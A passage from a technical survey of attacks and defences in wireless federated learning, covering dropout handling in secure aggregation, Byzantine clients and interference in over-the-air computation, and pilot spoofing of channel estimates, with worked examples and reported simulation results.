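1. Clients publish keys from which each pair can compute a common seed. A generator stretches the seed into a mask as long as the model.
2. Each client splits its secrets into shares and sends one share, encrypted, to every other client through the server.
3. Clients send their masked updates.
4. The server lists the clients whose updates arrived, and the clients sign the list.
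5. The remaining clients send the shares that the server needs to remove the leftover masks.

In the example, the first two clients return their shares of the third client's key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 2 and 10, and subtracts their sum, 12, from 20 to get 8.

A client that disconnects before the second exchange causes no problem, because no other client has used a mask shared with it. If it disconnects after the third exchange, its update has already arrived and still counts. Masks need repair only when a client disconnects between these two points. The repair requires a minimum number of clients, the *threshold*, to stay connected until the end. Otherwise, the server gets no sum.

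Each exchange therefore adds another chance for a client on a mobile link to fail. If a client has a 95% chance of completing each exchange, it has a 77% chance of completing all five. At 90% per exchange, this falls to 59%, so about 295 of 500 clients would finish, too few to meet a two-thirds threshold. The server also has to wait at each exchange for the slowest clients or for a deadline, which gives a jammer five opportunities to delay clients or make them miss a deadline.

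### False reports of dropout

This repair can expose a client's private value. If the third client's upload is late, the server may assume the client has left and ask the others for its key. When the −8 arrives, the server adds back 2 and 10 and recovers the client's private value, 4. A dishonest server can do the same on purpose by falsely claiming that a client has left.

Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by *double masking*. Each client adds a private mask and splits the mask's seed into shares for the other clients, as it does with its pairwise key. If the third client's private mask is 6, it sends −2. For each client, the server may request shares of either the pairwise key (if the client left) or the private seed (if it stayed), and honest clients never reveal both for the same client. A server that falsely reports the third client as gone can recover its pairwise masks, 2 and 10,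 but adding them to −2 gives 10, which is the client's update of 4 plus a private mask the server doesn't know.

The server could still give clients conflicting reports about who disconnected. With 60 clients and a threshold of 20, it could tell 20 clients that the third client had left and another 20 that it had stayed, and so collect enough shares of both secrets. The signed list in the fourth exchange is meant to prevent this. A client continues only if the number of signatures on one list reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 31, two contradictory lists would need 62 signatures, but there are only 60 clients, and honest clients sign only one list.

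Some clients may collude with the server and sign both. Bonawitz and colleagues require the threshold $t$ to satisfy $2t > n + c$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $c$ the number of colluders. With 60 clients and 19 colluders, $t$ must be at least 40, so the protocol can lose up to 20 clients. If the server could be trusted to follow the rules, a threshold of 20 would be enough and the protocol could lose up to 40. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same limit for losses during repair, $N - T - 1$ for $N$ clients and $T$ colluders. Protecting against a lying server halves the number of lost connections the protocol can tolerate here and requires an extra exchange.

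The signatures only help if the server can't invent clients. Otherwise it could pose as every other participant and collect all of one client's shares. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public registry that ties each key to a real client.

Some newer protocols give the shares to a small group of helpers instead of to everyone, but a server can also misreport which helpers are missing. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), each helper refuses to continue if the number of other helpers reported missing exceeds half the number of shares needed to recover a secret. This check requires no extra exchange of messages.

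### Deliberate dropout

An attacker who can block chosen clients, by jamming or from a router, can exploit the protocol's recovery from disconnections to disrupt training for everyone else. With 60 clients and a threshold of 40, blocking 21 stalls the round and wastes the work of the other 39. Without secure aggregation, the server would have averaged those 39 updates.

Losing a smaller number of clients adds to the server's computation. Bonawitz and colleagues timed their server on a model with 100,000 parameters in the worst case, where clients disconnected just before sending their masked updates.

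| Clients | None lost | 10% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

The times grow so fast because the server must regenerate every mask that a lost client shared with a survivor. With 500 clients and none lost, it regenerates 500 private masks. With 50 lost, it regenerates 450 private masks and 50 × 450 = 22,500 pairwise ones, for a total of 22,950, about 46 times as many. The test used a single processor thread. A real server could spread the work over many threads but would still have to generate the extra masks. The clients' computing time hardly changed.

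A malicious client can make others abandon the protocol without jamming them, by sending malformed messages. Bonawitz and colleagues point out this attack but leave identifying the culprit to future work. A client can also submit twice its true values, which is hard to notice when the server can't inspect individual updates.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) tested the combined effect of dropouts and false messages. Its devices work in small clusters that help each other recover the sum. With five clusters of six devices, recovery is guaranteed as long as $2e + s \le 3$, where $e$ is the number of malicious devices in a cluster and $s$ the number of dropouts. A malicious device counts double because the others have to find its false message as well as do without it. A cluster can therefore tolerate three dropouts, or one dropout and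 one malicious device. In tests on a standard set of activity recordings from phone sensors, recovery failed in every round when $2e + s$ reached 4, and the model's accuracy was 90.8%. Accuracy fell to 72.1% at 5 and 40.1% at 6. An attacker who controls one device in a cluster can therefore break the guarantee by blocking two others.

The dropout rate depends on how long the server chooses to wait for clients, as *Armadillo* (2025) notes. That protocol, built to withstand clients that break the rules, sets its parameters for at most 5% dropouts and 5% malicious clients. The dropout limit may be reasonable for accidental failures, but an attacker can keep jamming for longer than the server waits.

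### Cutting the number of exchanges

Secure aggregation can take up most of a training round even without an attack. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, found that it took up 86–91% of the time in their training runs. Later protocols reduce this time in several ways.

*LightSecAgg* has the server recover the combined mask of the remaining clients in one step, instead of recovering the secrets of each lost client as in the classic protocol. This makes the recovery work grow less steeply with the number of lost clients.

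*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) has each client split the update itself into shares instead of masking it. The client sends these shares, through the server, to a committee of other clients. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and returns only the total, and the server reconstructs the sum of the updates from these totals. If a client disconnects before uploading, the server has no leftover masks to remove.

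For 100,000 clients on 5G links and a model with 100,000 parameters, Mehmood and colleagues report a 4.6-fold speedup over OPA, an earlier protocol in which each client also uploads only once per round. They estimated transmission times from the amount of data, assuming speeds of 2 MB/s up and 20 MB/s down.

This puts a heavy load on the committee members. With a million clients and a million parameters, each member would download over 12 GB per round, which takes about ten minutes at 20 MB/s. A larger committee cuts this to 269 MB while keeping a threefold speedup, but that is still a large download for a phone. An attacker who could identify the committee members could also stall a round by blocking relatively few clients, although choosing a new committee at random each round makes this harder.

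### A single-message protocol for 5G

In *Standing Firm in 5G*, Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2025) have base stations remove the masks. Each phone and each base station sends one message per training round.

In the threat model, most of the 5G core network is trusted, including the part that authenticates phones. The application that runs the training and adds up the updates is not trusted, because a third party may supply it and may try to infer private data. The threat model excludes compromised phones and base stations.

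The protocol starts training only after 5G-AKA, 5G's standard authentication procedure, and protects later messages with the session keys from that procedure, so it needs no separate key registry. However, the core network helps derive the session keys, so it has to be trustworthy.

In a one-time setup, each phone chooses a secret and splits it into shares, and the core network passes one share to each base station in the region. In every round, the phone computes a mask from its secret and the round number, adds the mask to its update and sends the result to the application. The application sends the base stations a list of the phones whose updates arrived. Each base station adds up its shares for those phones, computes its portion of the combined mask and returns it. The application subtracts the combined mask from the sum of the masked updates.

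This works because the function that generates the masks is *key-homomorphic*, meaning that the masks of two secrets add up to the mask of their sum. As a toy version, let the mask be the secret times a public number for the round. If that number is 3 and two phones have secrets 2 and 5, their masks are 6 and 15. The total, 21, is also 7 × 3, so base stations that know only the sum of the secrets can produce the sum of the masks. (Multiplication would be easy to break, and real functions of this kind are far more complicated.)

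If a phone disconnects before uploading, the application leaves it off the list. Its absence leaves no unmatched masks in the other uploads, because no other phone has used a mask shared with it. Phones can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded, and base stations can also fail as long as enough shares remain.

Zhang and colleagues simulated eight phones and four base stations, any three of which could recover the combined mask. They compared their protocol with two others, Flamingo and e-SeaFL:

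- **Time.** The recurring part of the protocol was markedly faster than both. Phones did slightly more work during setup, because they computed masks for later rounds in advance.
- **Data sent.** Phones sent about as much as under e-SeaFL, and base stations far less. Flamingo sent more because its repair takes several exchanges.
- **Lost phones.** Accuracy declined only slightly as the number of phones fell from eight to two, over ten training rounds.
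- **Lost base stations.** Losing one made little difference. With two gone, the application could not recover the mask and training stalled.

The timings come from a simulation on one computer, with no phones or radio links. They probably also understate the real protocol's running time, because Zhang and colleagues generated the masks with ASCON, a fast cipher for small devices that is not key-homomorphic. Key-homomorphic functions are usually much slower.

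They also overstate the protocol's security, claiming that updates stay private even if the attacker controls the application and all but one of the base stations. In the tested setup, three of the four base stations hold enough shares to rebuild every phone's secret, so the protocol can withstand at most two dishonest ones.

False dropout reports remain a problem because the application itself checks that enough phones are on the list, and the base stations add up the shares for whichever phones it names. A dishonest application could send two lists that differ by one phone. The difference between the two combined masks would be that phone's mask, which would reveal its update. To prevent this, base stations would have to enforce a minimum list length and answer only one list per round, after confirming with each other that they had all received the same one.

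An attacker gains less from blocking phones than under the classic protocol, but more from cutting off base stations. In the simulation, losing two of the four base stations stopped training for the whole region. A radio jammer may not be able to cause this, since base stations usually connect to the core network by cable, but a fault or an attack in the operator's own network could.

### Missing privacy noise

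Even the sum of client updates and the finished model can reveal information about the people whose data was used, so many systems add random noise to meet a differential privacy limit. If no single party can be trusted to add the noise, each client adds a small portion, and only the total has to be large enough. For example, if each of 100 clients adds a hundredth of the required variance and 30 of them disconnect, the sum has only 70% of the required variance.

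A phone that disconnects during secure aggregation removes part of the noise that protected the other clients, whereas on an ordinary link it would interrupt only its own traffic.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) described this problem and suggested a conservative remedy, having each client add more noise from the start. In *SoK*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) give the rule for Gaussian noise. To allow for $t$ colluders and $s$ dropouts among $n$ clients, each client adds $1/(n - t - s)$ of the required variance instead of $1/n$. With 100 clients, 10 colluders and 30 dropouts, each adds 1/60. If every client is honest and stays connected, the noise in the sum has 1.67 times the required variance, which reduces accuracy.

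*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) found that privacy weakens gradually as clients drop out. Before publishing the model, the server can add the noise those clients would have contributed. This protects the clients' privacy from outsiders but not from the server, which has already received the less noisy sum.

Jiang and colleagues measured the privacy lost to dropouts, using a record of when real phones were available. They trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 16 per round, and a planned privacy limit of $\epsilon = 6$. The runs ended at $\epsilon = 8.6$ on one dataset and 7.9 on another. Roughly, one client's participation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, so going from 6 to 8.6 raises that limit from about 400 to about 5,400.

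One way to make up for the noise lost when clients disconnect is for every client to add extra noise and for the server to remove the excess. Suppose there are four clients, the sum needs noise with a variance of 1, and up to two clients may disconnect. Each client adds noise with a variance of 1/2, in separate parts of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6. If nobody disconnects, the clients reveal the seeds of the last two parts and the server subtracts those parts, which leaves 1/4 per client. If one disconnects, the other three reveal only the seeds of the 1/6 parts, which leaves 1/3 each. If two disconnect, the remaining two keep all their noise, 1/2 each. The total variance is 1 in every case. The clients also split the seeds among themselves as secret shares, so the server can remove the excess even if somebody disconnects during the removal.

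A dishonest server now has a reason to underreport dropouts. If two clients have left and the server claims that all four are present, the two remaining clients reveal both removable parts of their noise, and the sum keeps only half the required noise. Jiang and colleagues therefore have each client sign the round number when it uploads. The server must show the other clients a valid signature for every client it reports as present, and it can't forge one for a client that never uploaded.

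With dropout rates from 0% to 40%, this method kept $\epsilon$ at 6 and lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points compared with ordinary shared noise. It lengthened rounds by up to 34% when no clients dropped out and by up to 12% at a dropout rate of 30%, when there was less noise to remove.

With ordinary shared noise, a dropout rate of 40% raised $\epsilon$ to 8.3 on one dataset and 8.2 on another. A jammer could cause these dropouts deliberately, but would benefit only with access to the sums or the resulting models. The server already has that access and can produce the same effect by ignoring some uploads. The add-then-remove method protects against both attacks, up to the number of dropouts it was set to tolerate. If more clients than that are missing, the noise is again too small, and the remaining clients should refuse to unmask the sum.

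## Attacks on updates that are added together over the air

In over-the-air computation (AirComp), the clients' radio signals add together in the air, so the server receives only the sum of their updates, as it does with secure aggregation. This saves a lot of radio capacity, but the strength of a client's received signal determines how much its update counts. A transmitter that is powerful or close to the base station can therefore distort the model.

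### How the sum forms

In AirComp, a client sends each number in its update as the strength of a radio wave, without turning it into bits or packets. Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang (2025), in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, start from the signal that reaches the server from $K$ clients. For a server with one antenna, it is

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k\, p_k\, x_k + z$$

Here $x_k$ is one number from client $k$'s update, scaled to a standard size, $h_k$ is the effect of that client's channel, $p_k$ is how strongly the client transmits, and $z$ is noise. Without correction, the server would receive a sum in which each client's number is weighted by its channel.

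Each client therefore divides by its own channel estimate, setting $p_k = \sqrt{\rho}/h_k$. The channels cancel, and the server divides what it receives by $\sqrt{\rho}\,K$ to get the average:

$$\frac{y}{\sqrt{\rho}\,K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k + \frac{z}{\sqrt{\rho}\,K}$$

A larger $\rho$ makes the noise matter less. All clients have to use the same $\rho$, though, and none may exceed its power limit $P$, so the client with the weakest channel sets the value for everyone:

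$$\rho = P \min_k |h_k|^2$$

Suppose the power limit allows an amplitude of 1, the weakest client's channel is 0.05 and the strongest client's is 1. Then $\sqrt{\rho}$ is 0.05. The weakest client transmits at full power, while the strongest uses 1/20 of its maximum amplitude, or 1/400 of its maximum power.

A single client with very poor reception can make the sum too noisy to use, so designers usually exclude every client whose signal strength is below a threshold. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.2 on $|h_k|^2$, whose average is 1. Under the standard model of fading, this excludes about 18% of clients from each round. As with deadlines, this biases the model towards people with good reception.

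AirComp can cut transmission time by a factor of up to the number of clients, according to *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). Each parameter takes one use of the channel, however many clients there are. A 1 MHz band carries roughly a million symbols per second, so sending a model with a million parameters takes about one second per round, whether there are ten clients or a hundred. If the clients sent the same analogue signals one after another, ten clients would need about ten seconds and a hundred would need about a hundred.

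The clients must be within range of the same receiver and keep their timing and phase closely aligned, so AirComp suits a factory floor or a group of vehicles better than phones scattered across a country.

### An update twenty times the allowed size

In AirComp, the strength of the signal represents the number being sent, so a client can enlarge its update by transmitting with more power. On an ordinary link, more power makes the bits arrive more reliably but doesn't change the values they encode. The client with the channel of 1 in the example is supposed to reduce its amplitude to 0.05. If it transmits at 1 instead, it stays within its power limit, but its update arrives 20 times larger than an honest one.

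A ratio of 20 is plausible. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulates 40 clients at distances of 150 to 500 metres. Under its formula for signal loss, distance alone gives the nearest client's signal 3.8 times the amplitude of the farthest one's. Fading widens the gap. Among 40 clients with the same average channel, the weakest in a given round typically has about a sixth of the average amplitude.

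Suppose ten clients each send an update for one parameter. Nine honest clients send 1, to move the parameter up. The tenth is a *Byzantine client*, one that may send arbitrary false updates, and it sends −20. The sum is −11 and the average is −1.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction, slightly further than the honest clients would have moved it in the right one. If the attacker could send only −1, the average would be 0.8 and training would just slow down a little. To reverse the step, the attacker has to send a value below −9, which it can easily do if its channel is 20 times stronger than the weakest client's.

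When clients upload separately, the server can notice an update of −20 and clip or discard it. In AirComp it receives only the sum, −11. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2023) note in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning* that this rules out well-known checks such as Krum, which compares individual updates and picks one close to its neighbours. Secure aggregation also hides individual updates, but a client's signal strength doesn't affect how much its update counts, and only enrolled clients can contribute to the sum.

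### Interference from outside

Anyone with a transmitter can add to an AirComp sum. If an outside signal $i$ reaches the server's antenna during the transmission, the average changes by $i/(\sqrt{\rho}\,K)$. In the example, $\sqrt{\rho}\,K$ is 0.5, so a signal that arrives with amplitude 1 can shift the average by 2. On an encrypted 5G link, the same interference could delay or block updates but not change their values. One burst of jamming damages every client's contribution in AirComp, whereas with separate uploads a jammer has to jam each upload in turn.

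Outsiders have less control than malicious clients. A client knows its channel and the timing of the round, so it can make its false value arrive with the sign it wants. An outsider who doesn't know these things mostly adds random errors, which slow training and make the model less accurate but don't push it in a chosen direction.

Even random interference biases the result in *non-coherent* AirComp, which relaxes the strict phase alignment. The receiver works out the result from the energy it picks up, and interference always adds energy, so the error has the same sign every time. *Interference-Robust Non-Coherent Over-the-Air Computation for Decentralized Optimization* (2026) proposes a remedy for networks in which devices average with their neighbours. All the devices apply the same random rotation to their parameters before sending and undo it afterwards.

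For a single parameter, the rotation randomly multiplies the value by +1 or −1. If interference adds 2 to the received value, undoing the rotation leaves an error of +2 in some rounds and −2 in others. These errors average to zero over many rounds, but any single round can still be off by 2. The method depends on the jammer being unable to predict the signs, so it does not protect against a malicious participant, who has to know them to take part.

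Interference can be accidental as well as deliberate. *Combating Interference for Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025) treats signals from attackers, neighbouring cells and other tasks as one combined disturbance. Its defence uses a reconfigurable surface, a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves.

### Full-power voting

*BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence called best effort voting, in which every honest client transmits at its maximum power. Because clients with strong channels no longer have to turn their power down, an attacker gains less by refusing to do so.

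In one analysis, the most damaging attack on an AirComp system that trains in small steps is to compute an honest gradient, reverse its sign and send it at full power. Training still moves in the right direction on average if the honest clients together outweigh the attackers.

When honest clients divide by their channels, each counts only as much as the weakest client could manage at full power. An attacker counts as much as its own channel allows. For $U$ clients with similar radios and similar average channels, Fan and colleagues' condition makes one attacker worth $\sqrt{\pi U}/2$ honest clients, which is 2.8 for ten clients and 8.9 for a hundred. The number of attackers $N$ that training can survive is therefore

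$$N < \frac{U}{1+\sqrt{\pi U}/2}$$

For ten clients the limit is 2.6. Fan and colleagues print the formula without the division by two, which would give 1.5, but their own convergence condition leads to the version above. In their simulation of ten clients learning to recognise handwritten digits, training still worked with three attackers but went in the wrong direction with four, which also fits 2.6 better than 1.5.

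With full-power voting, an attacker has as much weight as an average honest client, and training still works as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker's channel is 1, the weakest honest client's is 0.05 and the other eight honest clients' are 0.5. If the honest clients reduce their power so that their signals all arrive as weak as the weakest client's, their combined weight is 0.45 against the attacker's 1. At full power their combined weight is 4.05, so they outvote the attacker.

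In the simulation, full-power voting kept converging with four attackers among ten clients, though more slowly. It also withstood a single attacker with the best channel of the ten, an attack that defeated the usual method. Without any attack, it performed about 2% worse than the usual method.

However, the attackers' values are still in the sum. Four attackers cancel the contributions of four of the six honest clients, so the average step shrinks to a fifth of its proper size. The honest clients' weights also become unequal, and the client with the channel of 0.05 has a tenth of the influence of those with 0.5. This does little harm if everybody's data are alike, as Fan and colleagues assume, but it could suppress rare data if the people who hold them live at the cell's edge. The half-of-all-clients limit also doesn't hold for an attacker with an illegal amplifier, because it assumes that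 attackers have the same power as everyone else.

### Groups and medians

A radio channel adds simultaneous updates together, so the server cannot take the median of the ten separate updates, which would ignore one extreme value. If clients transmit in groups, the server receives several sums and can take the median of the group averages. When the ten clients in the first example transmit in five random pairs, each in its own time slot, four pairs average 1 and the attacker's pair averages (1 − 20)/2 = −9.5. The median of the five averages is 1, and it would still be 1 if the attacker had sent −2,000.

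The server now needs five time slots instead of one, and the honest client that shared a slot with the attacker loses its influence for that round. Two attackers can corrupt at most two of the five pairs, but three attackers land in three different pairs two-thirds of the time, and then they control the median.

*Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Sifaou and Li, 2022) builds a full training method on grouping. The server draws new random groups each round, so the same honest client isn't always grouped with an attacker. It then combines the group results using their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For a single parameter, this is the ordinary median. Clients in later transmission slots can train a little longer while they wait, which recovers some of the lost time.

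Training provably ends up near the best model if there are fewer attackers than half the number of groups. With groups of $m$ clients, attackers must therefore make up less than $1/(2m)$ of all clients, which is 25% for pairs and 5% for groups of ten. Compared with taking a median over separate updates, putting ten clients in each slot uses 90% less airtime but tolerates a 90% smaller share of attackers.

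The guarantee also weakens before it runs out. The bound on the final error contains the factor

$$C_\alpha^2 = \left(\frac{2-2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of attackers divided by the number of groups. The factor is 4 without attackers, 9 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 36 at $\alpha = 0.4$. The proof also assumes a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

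The table shows the largest number of attackers each guarantee covers. The grouping column uses 20 groups, as in Sifaou and Li's experiments.

| Clients | Dividing by the channel, 1 slot | Full-power voting, 1 slot | Median of 20 groups, 20 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 19 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 49 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 499 | 9 |

Grouping's guarantee covers attackers of any strength, although grouping looks worst in the last row. The guarantees for the other two methods assume that attackers have ordinary radios and average channels, and ensure only that the model moves in the right direction.

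Medians work less well when clients hold different kinds of data. Sifaou and Li gave each client images of only a few digits and trained a small convolutional network for 500 rounds. The median treated groups with unusual digits as outliers. To address this, they used *resampling*, which averages two or three randomly drawn group results at a time and then takes the median of those averages.

| Attackers | No resampling | Averages of two | Averages of three | Evenly spread data, no resampling |
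|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 90.3% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 92.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 95.3% |

Without resampling, the defence lowered accuracy by about 30 points even with no attackers. Resampling recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but it lets one contaminated group corrupt several averages. With averages of three groups, the guarantee covers only three attackers instead of nine.

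The run with five attackers went past that limit and still reached 95.5%, but the attack was subtle and mild. In Sifaou and Li's tests on uneven data, the attackers all copied the update of one honest client, so that its data counted too much. On evenly spread data, Sifaou and Li tried harsher attacks, including large random values, which ruined the plain average even with few attackers but barely affected the median of groups.

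*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) computes a geometric median without dividing clients into groups. It uses the Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average, weighting each update by one divided by its distance from the previous result. A weighted average needs only two sums, which can be computed over the air. In the first example, the result goes from −1.1 to 0.74 to 0.97 in two repetitions. Each repetition takes another transmission, and if the clients calculate their own weights, a malicious client can claim a false one.

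### Grouping by reputation

Grouping clients at random wastes honest updates because attackers usually end up in most of the groups. Yao and colleagues had six attackers among their 40 clients. If the server splits 40 clients at random into two groups of 20, there is about a 2% chance that one group has no attackers. With five groups of eight, each group has a 24% chance of having none. If the server knew which clients were attackers, it could put all six in one group and keep the rest clean.

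FedSAC tries to identify attackers from the summed updates of groups of clients. It follows the *zero trust* approach, which gives no device lasting trust and keeps checking all of them. The server holds a small, clean dataset and computes its own update from it. It rejects any group whose summed update points in too different a direction from the server's. Clients in accepted groups gain reputation, and those in rejected groups lose it. One rejection is weak evidence against any single client, but an attacker's groups are rejected more often than an honest client's, so attackers end up with the lowest reputations after many rounds. The server gives the lowest-ranked clients a weight of zero and groups them together.

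FedSAC also groups clients with similar channels, so a client with poor reception limits only its own group. Yao and colleagues do this to reduce noise. It should also limit the attack in the worked example, since an attacker grouped with clients whose channels are equally strong has little unused power, unless it has lied about its channel.

The experiments covered three attacks, on tasks using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The attackers reversed the direction of the honest updates, sent random values or trained on wrong labels. The table compares FedSAC with random groups on the photographs, the harder task.

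| Attack | Gain in accuracy | Fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed updates | 6.2 points | 60% |
| Random values | 7.1 points | 67.5% |
| Wrong labels | 5.9 points | 54% |

On the digit data, the gain was about 4.5 points for reversed updates and smaller for the other two attacks, which the server took longer to recognise. For a fixed training time, FedSAC did best with two groups and random grouping with five, so FedSAC keeps more of AirComp's savings. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of attackers, FedSAC's accuracy fell only slightly, while random grouping's fell steeply.

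The server needs the number of attackers, because it labels that many of the lowest-ranked clients as malicious. Collecting clean data that represent all clients' data is also difficult and partly defeats the purpose of federated learning. With two groups of 20 clients, the attackers' group contains up to 14 honest clients whose data don't count in that round, and more than 20 attackers would leave no clean group.

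An attacker who behaves well for most of the training could keep a good reputation and attack late. Yao and colleagues respond that such a client is no longer really Byzantine. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stop the training, but much less so for one who needs only a few rounds to plant a particular error.

Without the reputation step, grouping clients by channel did no better than random grouping on the photographs, and sometimes did worse. Honest clients whose channels resembled the attackers' were repeatedly grouped with the attackers and lost their influence.

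### A histogram instead of a sum

Restricting what clients may send doesn't prevent these attacks by itself. In one digital version of AirComp that Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues describe, each client sends only a plus or minus sign for each parameter, and the server takes the majority. This stops a client from sending a value such as −20, but an attacker can still transmit its sign at a higher amplitude. If nine clients send +1 and an attacker sends −1 at 20 times their amplitude, the total is −11, and the server wrongly takes minus as the majority.

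*Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas, 2025) has each client send a value by choosing a slot instead of a signal strength. Each possible value has its own slot, which is a frequency or a moment in time, and a client transmits at standard strength in the slot for its value. When clients have the same value, their signals add up in that slot. The server gets a histogram of roughly how many clients sent each value, but doesn't learn which client sent which value.

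If the possible values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the nine honest clients in the example produce a bar of height 9 at 1. The attacker can add a bar of height 1 at −2, the lowest value. The server can then take a median or clean up the histogram before averaging. Martinez-Gost and colleagues remove very small bars as noise, cut off the extremes, and replace any bar that differs sharply from its neighbours with their average.

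In one study, 50 clients, three of them malicious, trained a digit recogniser. With the plain analogue sum, it reached 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten digits. With the cleaned histogram, it did almost as well as when trained with no attackers and no noise. In a larger simulation with 10,000 transmitters and 256 possible values, but no model training, the error hardly rose as the share of attackers grew. The study covers cases with up to as many attackers as honest clients.

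Two assumptions make this result look stronger than it is. First, all the attackers choose the same slot, which produces a conspicuous bar. Attackers who spread over neighbouring slots would be harder to separate from honest clients. Second, the attackers transmit at normal strength. Martinez-Gost and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could do more damage by raising their power, but leave this case out. If the attacker in the running example raised its power, its bar at −2 would be 20 units high and the median would be −2. The server could still notice that something was wrong, because ten clients transmitting at normal strength can't produce a total of 29.

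The histogram needs a slot for each possible value of each parameter, so with 16 values it takes 16 times the radio resources of a plain sum. With 50 clients, that is still less than giving each client its own analogue slot. With 256 values, it takes about five times as much as separate client slots, so there is no longer a reason to use AirComp.

### Simulations and standard 5G

These attacks are impossible when a model trains over 5G's standard data channels, because those channels don't add signals together. The base station gives each phone its own share of the spectrum and decodes each packet separately. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues stress that AirComp can't be added to such a system through software alone. Some existing features would help, such as the timing corrections that 5G sends to phones, but the scheduler would have to let many phones transmit in the same slot.

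The accuracy figures for all these attacks and defences come from simulations, mostly with 10 to 50 clients and small image-recognition models. Xiao and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to practical implementation. A real system could perform better or worse. Real radios drift out of phase, which would make it harder for an attacker to deliver an exact false value. But the drift would also distort the sum of the honest updates, making attacks harder to distinguish from ordinary faults.

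Fan and colleagues, Sifaou and Li, and Martinez-Gost and colleagues also assume that every client knows its channel perfectly. Each client divides its signal by its channel estimate, so an attacker who falsifies the pilot signals could make honest clients distort the sum.

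## Falsified channel measurements and training signals

A wrong channel estimate normally slows a phone's connection. In AirComp it also changes how much a client's update counts, because each client divides its signal by its own estimate. Some federated models also use channel measurements as their training data. An attacker who falsifies the measurements can therefore weaken the clients' privacy or corrupt the model without directly altering any update.

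### Pilot spoofing

A receiver has to know a pilot signal in advance, so pilots are generally public and an attacker can transmit the same one. *Random-Training-Assisted Pilot Spoofing Detection and Secure Transmission* (Tian, Li and Liu, 2016) analyses an attacker who does this while a phone is sending its pilot to a base station.

Let $\mathbf h$ be the phone's channel to the base station and $\mathbf g$ the attacker's, each a list with one number per antenna. If the phone transmits with power $P$ and the attacker with power $P_E$, the base station's estimate of the phone's channel is

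$$\hat{\mathbf h} = \sqrt{P}\,\mathbf h + \sqrt{P_E}\,\mathbf g + \text{noise}$$

The base station can't separate the two parts, because both arrive on the same pilot. When uplink and downlink share a frequency, the base station assumes the channel is the same in both directions and shapes its downlink beam to match $\hat{\mathbf h}$, so part of the beam points at the attacker.

The table applies the formulas of Tian and colleagues to a base station with 32 antennas, a 100-symbol pilot received at ten times the noise power, and an attacker whose channel is as good as the phone's. Signal quality is the average signal-to-noise ratio, as a multiple of what one antenna would deliver.

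| Attacker's pilot power | Signal quality at the phone | Signal quality at the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 1.0 |
| Same as the phone's | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Four times the phone's | 7.2 | 25.8 |

On an encrypted link, pilot spoofing gives the attacker a clearer copy of data it can't read and slows the phone's download. In federated learning, this download is the global model, so the client starts training late and may miss the deadline. The attack is more serious without encryption, because Maity and Chakrabarti's method of sending only the changes protects a client's model as long as the listener can't receive the downlink, and pilot spoofing is a way to receive it.

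Tian and colleagues also propose a detector. After the pilot, the phone sends random bits that nobody else knows. The base station guesses the bits, uses its guesses to estimate the channel again, and repeats this until the result settles. The new estimate should match the one from the pilot unless there was an attack, in which case the two differ by roughly the attacker's contribution. The base station can then shape a beam that sends no signal toward the attacker. The analysis assumes that the attacker stays silent during the random bits, since it can't copy them. An attacker that transmitted something else then would make the comparison harder.

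The same equation applies to networks with many access points. In *Anti-Malicious ISAC* (2025), the spoofer is a monitor working for the defenders. It sends a suspect's pilot to overhear the suspect's traffic better.

When uplink and downlink use different frequencies, the phone measures the channel and reports it to the base station, and researchers have proposed neural networks to compress the report. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (2026) examines how a false pilot, or training signal, affects this process. The interference that most damages the phone's estimate isn't always the interference that most damages the base station's reconstruction of the channel, so a defender who checks only the phone's estimate could miss the worse attack. The paper proposes training the compression network on contaminated measurements as a countermeasure.

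In AirComp, the server sends the pilot and the clients measure it. If an outsider's interference makes a client's estimate twice the true value, the client's update arrives at half its proper weight, while an estimate of half the true value doubles the weight. If the true channel is 0.5 and the estimate is −0.5, the update is subtracted from the sum.

### Reflecting surfaces

An attacker can also change the channel itself with a reconfigurable surface, a reflecting panel that can spoil channel estimates without transmitting anything. *Combating Interference for Over-the-Air Federated Learning* uses the same kind of panel to protect an AirComp sum.

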